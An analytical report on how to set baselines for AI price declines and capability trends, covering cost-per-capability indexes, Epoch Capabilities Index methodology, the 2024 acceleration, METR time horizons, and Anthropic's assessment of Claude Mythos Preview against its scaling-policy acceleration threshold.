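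There is some reason to expect the price of reaching a milestone to fall more slowly as the milestone becomes easier. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into bands of scores, the cost of reaching the top band fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the cost of reaching the bottom band by a factor of only 1.7. A hard milestone is expensive when a leading model first reaches it, so cheaper models have a lot of room to undercut that price. By the time the milestone is easy, most of the fall in price has already happened. An analyst who extends the early rate will therefore eventually report a stall at every milestone.

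Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Higher spending also explains part of the improvement in scores. Among the best-value models, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year with cost held constant. Among the seven models that had set new records, however, controlling for cost made no difference. A capability baseline fitted to the 1.30 rate may overestimate progress for models that run on a fixed budget.

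Estimated price declines are slowest when an index covers the whole market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes list prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026 and estimates each model's capability from 64 benchmarks. In a regression that holds capability constant, prices fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or by a factor of 1.7. Individual models already on sale got only 7% cheaper a year. Nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

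*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar method but weights models by how much people use them, starts in February 2024 and also adjusts for features such as speed. It finds that prices fell by 71% a year, a factor of 3.4. Weighting by use made the decline steeper in the one subset where Zhu could test it, which may explain part of the difference.

The table compares these rates for a service that costs $1 today. Suppose that a year later the same capability costs 20 cents and the number of tokens per task hasn't changed.

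| Source of the rate | What it follows | Expected price | Observed divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 50× | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 2 cents | 10 |
| Roodman, 13× | Questions answered the cheapest way at a fixed score | 8 cents | 2.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 5.3× | GPQA Diamond runs by best-value models | 19 cents | 1.1 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 3.4× | Tokens across the market, weighted by use | 29 cents | 0.7 |
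| Zhu, 1.7× | Tokens across the market, unweighted | 60 cents | 0.3 |

With a limit of 2, the same 20-cent price counts as a stall in the top two rows, routine in the next two and a sudden collapse in the last. The cost of completing a task at a fixed score is the best starting point for an alarm about capability, because it includes the extra tokens and lets the buyer pick the cheapest setting. Market-wide indexes are suited to questions about what customers pay.

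### Price movements in 2026

In Zhu's index, all of the decline came in 2025. From January to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price rose by about 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year over the whole period. An analyst using the 2025 trend as a baseline would have reported that the decline in price had stalled, although seven months is short for a series in which two months account for half of the total fall.

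The first version of Zhu's paper reported a faster price decline, about 52% a year, because its data ran to August 2026. Zhu had taken earlier prices from archived web pages and August's from live ones, which listed a largely different set of offers. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 were missing in August. The median price change for the 203 models priced in both months was zero, so most of August's apparent fall came from the change of source. Ending the series in July lowered the estimated decline to 40% a year.

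The choice of capability scale mattered just as much. Six of the ten benchmarks that link the older and newer models in Zhu's index showed signs that developers may have trained on the test questions. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998). But when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the estimated yearly price decline shrank from 59% to 32%, because the index depends on the distances between models' capability scores, which can change even when the ranking doesn't.

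Developers cut some prices that summer. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and that of the mid-tier Terra from $2.50 to $2, but kept its flagship, Sol, at $5. Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash from $1.50 to an introductory $0.75 within weeks of its July launch. Anthropic had launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and planned to raise the price to $3 in September, but cancelled the increase.

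Luna's price cut shows how much one pricing decision can move a residual. At a rate of 13 times a year, a fivefold fall in price takes seven and a half months, but OpenAI made this cut without releasing a new model. If the $0.0004 per question in the earlier comparison reflects the lower price, and OpenAI cut output prices in proportion, Luna would have cost $0.002 per question before the cut. At that price, the fall since o3 would have been 145-fold, or 3 times the trend instead of 15 times.

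Some price increases were already scheduled. Gemini 3.6 Flash and its successor, 3.7 Flash, return to $1.50 on January 1, 2027. Epoch AI's 2025 method would miss these increases because it keeps only new lows, so a temporary discount can stay in the baseline after it expires. Gundlach and colleagues also exclude price increases, reasoning that they usually happen when a cheap host stops offering an old model.

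### How margins and chip shortages bend the line

The price of a model is the cost of serving it multiplied by a markup, and developers can't cut the markup forever. On AIME, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 11.7 a year across all models and 4.7 for open models. Suppose that falling markups caused the whole gap, and that the next year markups stop falling while technology improves at the same rate as before. The price would then fall by a factor of 4.7 and end up 2.5 times as high as the baseline predicts. This would trigger the alarm for a slowdown, although only the markup cuts had stopped.

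Some margins seem to have been large. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, notes that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek offered R1 for $0.55, and concludes that the premium for reasoning reflected market power. R1's price shows that a reasoning model could sell for far less, but not what o1 cost OpenAI to run. Du also finds that prices in the pooled data began falling faster in May 2024, when GPT-4o and the cheap DeepSeek-V2 arrived, and attributes the change to competition. Epoch AI's fastest trends also began in 2024, though Epoch found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had caused them.

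According to Du, economy models halve in price every 1.1 years and mid-tier ones every 1.55 years, while flagship prices show almost no trend. The flat flagship trend is partly a result of how Du defines the tiers. Models count as flagships if they cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a leading model that sells for less moves to a lower tier. OpenAI held Sol at $5 while cutting the prices of its cheaper models, which is better evidence that flagship prices behave differently.

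A chip shortage can instead keep the price above its trend line. On GPQA Diamond, the price falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, which is the product of 3.2 for algorithms, 1.4 for hardware and 1.2 for competition, allowing for rounding. If algorithms improve by the same 3.2 in the next year, but scarce chips make computing 40% more expensive and developers with more customers than capacity don't cut their margins, the price falls by a factor of only 2.3. That leaves it at 2.3 times the expected level, which is enough to trigger the alarm even though the pace of research hasn't changed.

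Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in late 2026, according to a November overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Our latest work* also lists an estimate that total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before, because running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. An analyst who corrects for hardware using arithmetic alone would mistakenly attribute that gain to algorithms.

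The usual baselines discard price increases, so a shortage would first appear in them as a run of months without a new low, just as a pause in research would. The prices of models already on sale can help tell the two apart, because a slowdown in research can't make an unchanged model more expensive. If hosts raise their prices for the same open model while chip rents are also rising, a shortage is the more likely cause.

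## The 2024 change of slope in capability trends

On several measures, the leading models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. Chip shortages and pricing decisions don't directly distort trends in capability scores, but these trends depend on how analysts combine many tests into one scale and which period they use to estimate the slope. An analyst who still uses the pre-2024 slope will find nearly every new record surprising.

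### How the ECI scores models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. For model m on benchmark b, it gives

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

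Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

One fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link their tests.

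The fit determines only relative positions. As Ho and colleagues explain, adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Ho and colleagues' original units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. GPT-4.5 was therefore a third of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which converts to an ECI of 136.7, close to the 137.6 that Epoch AI gave it in September 2026 using newer data.

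A rate of 14 points a year is thus 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 every year. Choosing two other reference models would change the number of points but not the ratio between two slopes.

A single overall score also hides specialization. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September 2026 with an overall score of 166. It scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, where it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. An alarm for one domain could therefore have gone off for this model while an alarm for the other did not.

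### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI first reported the change of slope using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record on release and fitted two straight lines meeting at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The best fit put it on April 8, 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

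A change of slope was likely but not certain, and estimates of its size and date were imprecise because they came from 17 data points. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one and 1.3 to 3.1 for their ratio. The break could have fallen anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also compared the bent line with a single straight one, using two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The bent line scored better in 90% of resampled datasets on one criterion and in about 80% on the stricter one.

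One of the 17 records probably has the wrong date. The dataset lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 in May 2024. Epoch AI's later data list two versions of that model, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from late September with 132.7. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored higher by late September, so the second version never held the record. If the first analysis attached the September version's score to the May date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should replace Gemini 1.5 Pro among the records.

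Refitting the 17 points with that substitution moves the break by only about a month, to mid-May 2024, and gives slopes of about 8.2 and 16.2. The main finding still holds, but the slope ratio rises from 1.85 to 1.98, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used to declare an acceleration. A single misdated model can therefore shift the ratio almost enough to change whether the trend counts as an acceleration.

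### Separate lines for reasoning models

In September 2026 Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to record-setting reasoning models, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, and record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line rises 6. The ratio of the unrounded slopes is 2.2, which is above the limit of 2.

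The estimate of the earlier slope fell from 8 to 6 partly because the second analysis started later. The first analysis began with models from late 2021, so its slow segment included the rise from Gopher, at 104, to GPT-4, at about 126. The second began at GPT-4, after which the record hardly moved for almost a year. The next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points higher.

The two lines also don't have to meet. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. A continuous line can only approximate such a jump by rising steeply before it. That probably explains why the break in the first analysis fell in April, and why the interval for that break ended more than three weeks before the first reasoning model appeared.

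Whether GPT-4.5 was ahead of or behind the trend depends on which of the two lines it is compared with. On the day of its release, its score of 137.6 was 2 points above the non-reasoning line but 6 below the reasoning line. An analyst could correctly have called it either a good result for a model of its kind or a sign that OpenAI had fallen behind.

Epoch AI's division is rough because it counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, although some were not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also notes that several changes came within the same few months: models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), and models spent more compute on each question. The dates alone can't show which of these caused the change of slope.

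### Testing eight curves on later models

That report, published in April 2026, had tested whether a change of slope was the best description at all. It compared eight curves on four measures:

- the ECI
- the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
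- an index built from WeirdML

METR's measure grows by multiplication, so Epoch AI used its logarithm.

Three of the curves consisted of straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five allowed growth to speed up smoothly. They ranged from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, with a quadratic, a power law and an exponential in between.

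Epoch AI tested the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test. The main score was the average size of the errors in predictions up to six months ahead. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in the days between records so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. To see which curves were close to the best, it removed individual observations or blocks of data and checked whether the ranking changed.

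Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

That leaves open which baseline an alarm should use. Suppose one baseline rises 14 points every year, while an accelerating one rises 14 points in the first year and 18 in the second. If the frontier keeps rising at 14 points a year, after two years it will match the first baseline but be 4 points below the second.

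Hindsight also gave the winning curve a slight advantage in the test. Epoch AI held back later scores, but it already knew that reasoning models should have a separate trend line. Someone making forecasts in June 2024 would not have known this.

### Why WeirdML showed no acceleration

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's format may be the reason. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of task. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis might have missed a real acceleration.

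If the format explains the gap between WeirdML and the ECI, the gap shows that the acceleration did not reach every kind of programming. If the gap instead results from having too few early data, it is weak evidence about progress. Running more old models on WeirdML now would extend the early record and help to distinguish these explanations.

The three measures that accelerated are only partly independent of one another. The ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index, and all three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A baseline of 14 points a year is therefore safer for predicting another ECI score than, for example, the quality of legal advice.

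### METR's revised task suite

In January 2026 METR revised its time-horizon tests, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, compares the old headline estimate of a doubling every 7 months with doublings every 4 months for models from 2024 and 2025 and every 3 months for models from 2025 alone. Its overall estimate is about 3.5 months, which raises the expected growth over a year from 3.3-fold to more than 10-fold.

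Only part of that change can come from the new tasks, because the two headline figures also cover different years. METR had already noted in its original report that time horizons might have been doubling every 3 to 5 months since 2024, but it based that estimate on only six models. The revision made the faster rate more credible and moved it from a side note to the main result.

The size of the estimated speedup also depends on the method. Epoch AI had earlier fitted a line with one bend to data from the old suite and found that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. That would shorten a 7-month doubling time to 5 months, compared with 3.5 months in the later estimate.

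The choice of baseline affects whether a single model appears to be ahead of trend. On the old suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes that November. With a doubling every 7 months, the expected value for Opus 4.5 was about 196 minutes, and its score was 1.5 times that. With a doubling every 3.5 months, the expected value was 279 minutes, so Opus 4.5 was on trend. Neither result would trigger an alarm set at twice the expected value, and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 109 minutes to 20 hours, so its score is weak evidence for choosing between the baselines. After a full year, however, the two expected values differ by a factor of 3.3.

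Readers of the post disagreed about whether the faster pace had lasted. One argued that the horizon for 80% success had grown quickly until OpenAI's o3 and then returned to its earlier rate. Another pointed to a METR employee who suspected that noise had inflated recent estimates of the 50% horizon. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. Analysts would then report a slowdown if their baseline was a 3.5-month doubling time, but a return to normal if they had kept 7 months.

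### Claude Fable 5.2 against the old and new slopes

The ECI showed no sign of such a slowdown by November 2026. On November 11, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had set a record of 174. The table compares that score with several baselines. All but the last start from GPT-5's score of 150 on August 7, 2025. The single-line slope comes from refitting the first analysis's 17 records without a break in the trend.

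| Baseline | Expected score, November 9, 2026 | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year, the first estimate after the break | 169.4 | +5 |
| 14 points a year, reasoning models | 167.6 | +6 |
| 10.9 points a year, one line with no break | 163.7 | +10 |
| 8 points a year, the first estimate before the break | 160.1 | +14 |
| 8.3 points a year, continued from April 2024 | 150.9 | +23 |

The bottom two rows use almost the same slope but differ by 9 points because their starting levels differ. A projection that starts from GPT-5 includes all the extra progress made between April 2024 and August 2025 in its baseline, so only later gains count as unexpected. An analyst who uses this baseline to say that a model is "14 points above the old trend" has already moved the old trend upwards.

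Fable 5.2 is six points above the first baseline, which rises 14 points a year, so it looks about five months early. It is 14 points above the second baseline, which rises 8 points a year, so by that measure it looks 21 months early. Someone using the first baseline might look for an ordinary explanation, such as a larger training run, while someone using the second would look for a change in how Anthropic builds its models.

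Epoch AI's own line, fitted to all record-setting reasoning models rather than only those from GPT-5 onward, gives almost the same result. It predicted 167.9 for November 9, with a 90% interval for the next record of about 164.3 to 173.9. Fable 5.2's published score of 174 is at the upper edge of that interval, and because the score is rounded, the exact value could be inside or outside it. The result is unusual, but a strong case that the slope has changed again would need at least one more like it.

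The choice of slope also affects how routine releases are judged. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. This was in line with the newer baseline, Epoch AI's reasoning line, which it exceeded by half a point, but it was about 6 points above a line rising 8 points a year from GPT-5.

The drawback of adopting the faster slope is that it treats the acceleration as normal. If growth fell back to 8 points a year, the alarm would show a 6-point shortfall after twelve months, even though the frontier had only returned to its earlier pace. The 14-point baseline is suitable for detecting changes since 2024, but the analyst still needs the old slope to measure how much faster AI now improves than it did before reasoning models.

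### Whether the scale itself moved

The comparison with GPT-5 depends on its score still being 150. Epoch AI kept that score, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130, when it changed the index's statistical method in November 2026.

The definition of the upper anchor has been less stable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting to 150, while the Epoch AI data behind the April 2024 estimate have the high setting at 150. If the high setting is more capable, the same 20 points between the anchors now cover a slightly larger difference in capability. For example, if the high setting would have scored 151 on the original scale, moving the anchor would multiply every gap between scores by 20/21, and a trend of 15 points a year would become 14.3 without any change in progress.

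Each update refits all the models together, so scores other than the anchors can change. Epoch AI warns that this may happen even when a model has no new test results. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September 1, they were 162.5 and 161.7. Refits can also change the order of models. In the data for the April 2024 estimate, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2 points, but in the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

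GPT-6 Astra's score moved further. It was 166 on September 16, almost exactly on the trend line, according to *Alexander Barry*, an Epoch AI staff page that lists reports on the index. In the November 11 newsletter it was 169, 3 points above the same line. On November 4, Epoch AI had replaced the index's fitting method with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each score.

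The new method is the most likely cause, although additional test results could also have raised Astra's score. Ho and colleagues' original method gave each percentage point of error the same weight and penalized large parameter values, which may have held down the highest scores. The Epoch AI method has no such penalty on capability, and it assumes that results vary less when the expected score is near 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's typical noise is 5 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 2.2 points at 95%. A 3-point lead near the top of the benchmark therefore counts for more than twice as much as the same lead in the middle, which could push the strongest models further apart.

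The trend of 14 points a year comes from scores under the old method, while Fable 5.2's score of 174 comes from the new one. Astra's lead over GPT-5 grew from 16 points in September to 19 in November, an increase of about a fifth. If the new method widened every later model's lead over GPT-5 by the same proportion, 14 points a year on the old scale would be 16.6 on the new one. Fable 5.2's expected score would then rise from 167.6 to 170.9, and its residual would fall from 6 points to 3. Because the published scores are rounded, the adjusted residual could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 points.

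If only Astra's score changed, because of new test results, the residual stays at 6. Refitting the trend to every record holder's score in the November release would settle the question, and an analyst should do so before treating Fable 5.2 as a departure. Until then, its lead over the 14-point trend could be half as large as it looks. The gap to the older 8-point slope would also shrink, but only to about 12 points after the same stretch, so the verdict still depends mostly on the 2024 change.

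## Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to check whether AI is speeding up its research. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners for cyber defense because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's capability trend had steepened before that model. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on which breakpoint the analyst chose.

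The size of the bend mattered because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. One threshold is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of its pace, caused by AI doing the research. Only the part of a speedup due to AI counts, since hiring people or buying chips can also speed up progress. Anthropic therefore uses the index mainly to rule acceleration out, because if capabilities in general aren't improving faster, AI is probably not speeding them up. But slower growth in compute could hide a speedup from AI.

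### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduces the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, which adds internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's index. The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

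To measure the trend, Anthropic scores each model at several settings, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, and keeps the best score. It drops any model that did not beat all of Anthropic's earlier models. It then fits two straight lines and calculates the ratio of their slopes, as Ho and colleagues did. Ho and colleagues used the best-fitting breakpoint, while Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

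### Why the ratio ran from 1.86 to 4.3

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis of the result, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

The earlier slope barely changes, while the later one more than doubles. When the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, the later segment contains only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released two months apart. No other models average out the noise, so any error in either score directly affects the slope.

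A simplified example shows how much the breakpoint matters. Suppose the old trend rises 13.6 points a year, every earlier model lies exactly on it, and a new model lands 5.8 points above it. Anthropic later reported these figures for its trend and for Mythos Preview. The slope after the breakpoint is then the slope of a line from the breakpoint to the new model.

| Breakpoint | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
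|---|---|---|
| 2 months before the new model | 48.4 | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months before | 29.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 months before | 19.4 | 1.4 |

The first two rows roughly match the positions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. The model is 5.8 points above the trend in every row, yet an alarm with a limit of 2 goes off clearly in the first row, barely in the second and not in the third. Anthropic's ratios also fall on both sides of 2. With a breakpoint two months back, a new model needs to be only 2.3 points above the trend to double the slope.

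The exact size of the jump is also unclear. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart. A rise of eight points in two months is a slope of 48 points a year, about 3 times the earlier slope. A slope of 67.4 points a year would need a rise of about 11 points, so either the reading is off or Anthropic's fitted line starts below Opus 4.6's actual score. Each point of error changes the slope by 6 points a year. The slope also depends on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, a rise of eight points would have given a slope about twice the earlier one.

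These differences affect forecasts. The analysis gets the "eight months" in its title by multiplying two months by the highest ratio. Assuming that METR's time horizon doubles with every three months of ordinary progress, it projects a rise from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. The same method gives 28 hours with the lowest ratio, and 48 hours with the eight-point rise read off the chart, which is equivalent to about six months of progress.

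### Uncertainty about the score

Mythos Preview's score had wide error bars, largely because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. A test that a model has nearly mastered gives little information about how much more the model can do. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI is on the public index, a model 13 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 94%, and one 16 points above should score 97%. The same three-point gap would raise the expected score from 50% to 65% if the weaker model's capability equaled the benchmark's difficulty.

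Anthropic calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This probably understates the uncertainty, because the random selections overlap heavily. If the index were a simple average, the results would vary only about half as much as averages of independent samples the size of the full set. In June 2026 Anthropic restated Mythos Preview's score as 158.9, with an interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Over two months, an interval that wide corresponds to a range of 40 points a year in the slope.

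Anthropic also tested the slope ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It then refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. It described the ratio as relatively stable but said that the size of the bend varied significantly between tests, and it gave no figures for the tests. The evidence for an upward bend is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

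Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. The error bars don't include this uncertainty, because every refit uses benchmarks from Anthropic's own collection.

Cybersecurity results show how large the effect can be. *How good is Mythos?* pooled several cyber evaluations and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put it 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI explains that some earlier comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of the model, and that many of the tests were nearly saturated. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, but the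 gap was much wider on newer, harder tests.

The reference group also matters, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an outside conversion of the AECI to the public scale, which put Mythos Preview at about 161. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models implies about 159.5 for that date, so Mythos Preview would be only 1.5 points, or just over a month, ahead of the industry. Todd had heard that even 161 was slightly too high. The conversion uses Anthropic's data, so it is not an independent check. Its result is compatible with Anthropic's comparison, because Anthropic had been behind on the public index, and a company that catches up moves faster than its own past trend without changing the industry's.

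### Anthropic's four reasons for ruling out AI

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress and gave four reasons, but outsiders can check only some of them.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is that it traced the gains it could identify to human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret, so outsiders can't check this, although it gave external reviewers more information.

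Anthropic also argues that the bend can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up research, because its staff built Mythos Preview with the help of earlier models. The argument is sound, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as a cause of the bend. If earlier, weaker models did cause part of it, Mythos Preview would probably speed up research even more.

Outsiders can partly check the argument about productivity. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, this was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so Anthropic estimates that the productivity gain speeds up overall progress less than 2-fold, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Anthropic has not published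 its estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which matters more than the survey.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that a 4-fold gain in productivity would speed up progress about 1.75-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, his figures imply a power of 0.4, and a 5.6-fold productivity gain would double the pace. Anthropic's figures imply a power of about 0.19, so the 4-fold gain would speed up progress only 1.3-fold. Anthropic was therefore close to its threshold by Greenblatt's figures but far from it by Anthropic's own.

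Still, only uplift from earlier models could have caused the bend. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated a median twofold gain from Opus 4.6. Even with Greenblatt's higher exponent, that would speed up progress only 1.3-fold, less than the lowest slope ratio of 1.86. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR found with software engineers. AI assistance therefore probably explains at most part of the bend, and this argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's secret research.

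Early claims inside Anthropic held that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. When the company investigated, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Outsiders don't have the records to check these findings. Anthropic also acknowledges some selection bias, since it followed up claims of success and could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

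Anthropic based its overall decision mostly on daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### What Opus 4.7 added

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 fitted a single line to the company's eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

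Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points is equivalent to being about five months early at a rate of 13.6 points a year. This figure is more useful than the slope ratio because it doesn't require choosing a breakpoint, though it still depends on which models are used to fit the line.

Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio calculation because it scored below Mythos Preview. The ratios therefore stayed the same, and the release is not proof that the bend was a fluke. A model exactly on the old trend would not have matched Mythos Preview's score until September 2026. Until then, the same rule would have excluded every on-trend release, so a return to the old trend could not have switched off the alarm.

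Opus 4.7 also came out too soon to be a test of whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version of Mythos Preview only about seven weeks earlier, on February 24.

Opus 4.7 did not confirm the bend either. If the faster trend had applied to every new Anthropic model, Opus 4.7 should have scored at least as high as Mythos Preview, but it scored about 4.5 points lower. That gap seems fairly robust, because it was still 4.2 points when Anthropic recalculated the scores in May with 11 evaluations instead of 25 (154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview). Anthropic had two models of different strength at the same time, and a single trend line can't describe both.

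### Whether Mythos Preview was simply larger

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took Opus 4.7's result as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. On this view, Opus-tier models stayed on the old trend line, and the gap between them and Mythos Preview measures the benefit of a larger model.

There is some evidence for that. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about 5 times as much to use, which suggests a model about 5 times as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, Capybara, that was larger than Opus. Price is only a rough guide to size because it also depends on the scarcity of chips and Anthropic's markup.

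A fivefold increase in model size would be about enough to account for the 5.8 points. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the benefit of extra compute converts to roughly 4 points on the public ECI scale for every 2.7-fold increase. At that rate, gaining 5.8 points would take 4.3 times as much compute as the trend already includes. A model 5 times as large, trained on the same data, would use 5 times as much compute and gain about 6.4 points. The match is encouraging but uncertain, because the estimate comes from only twelve Llama models and a point on the AECI may not equal a point on the public index.

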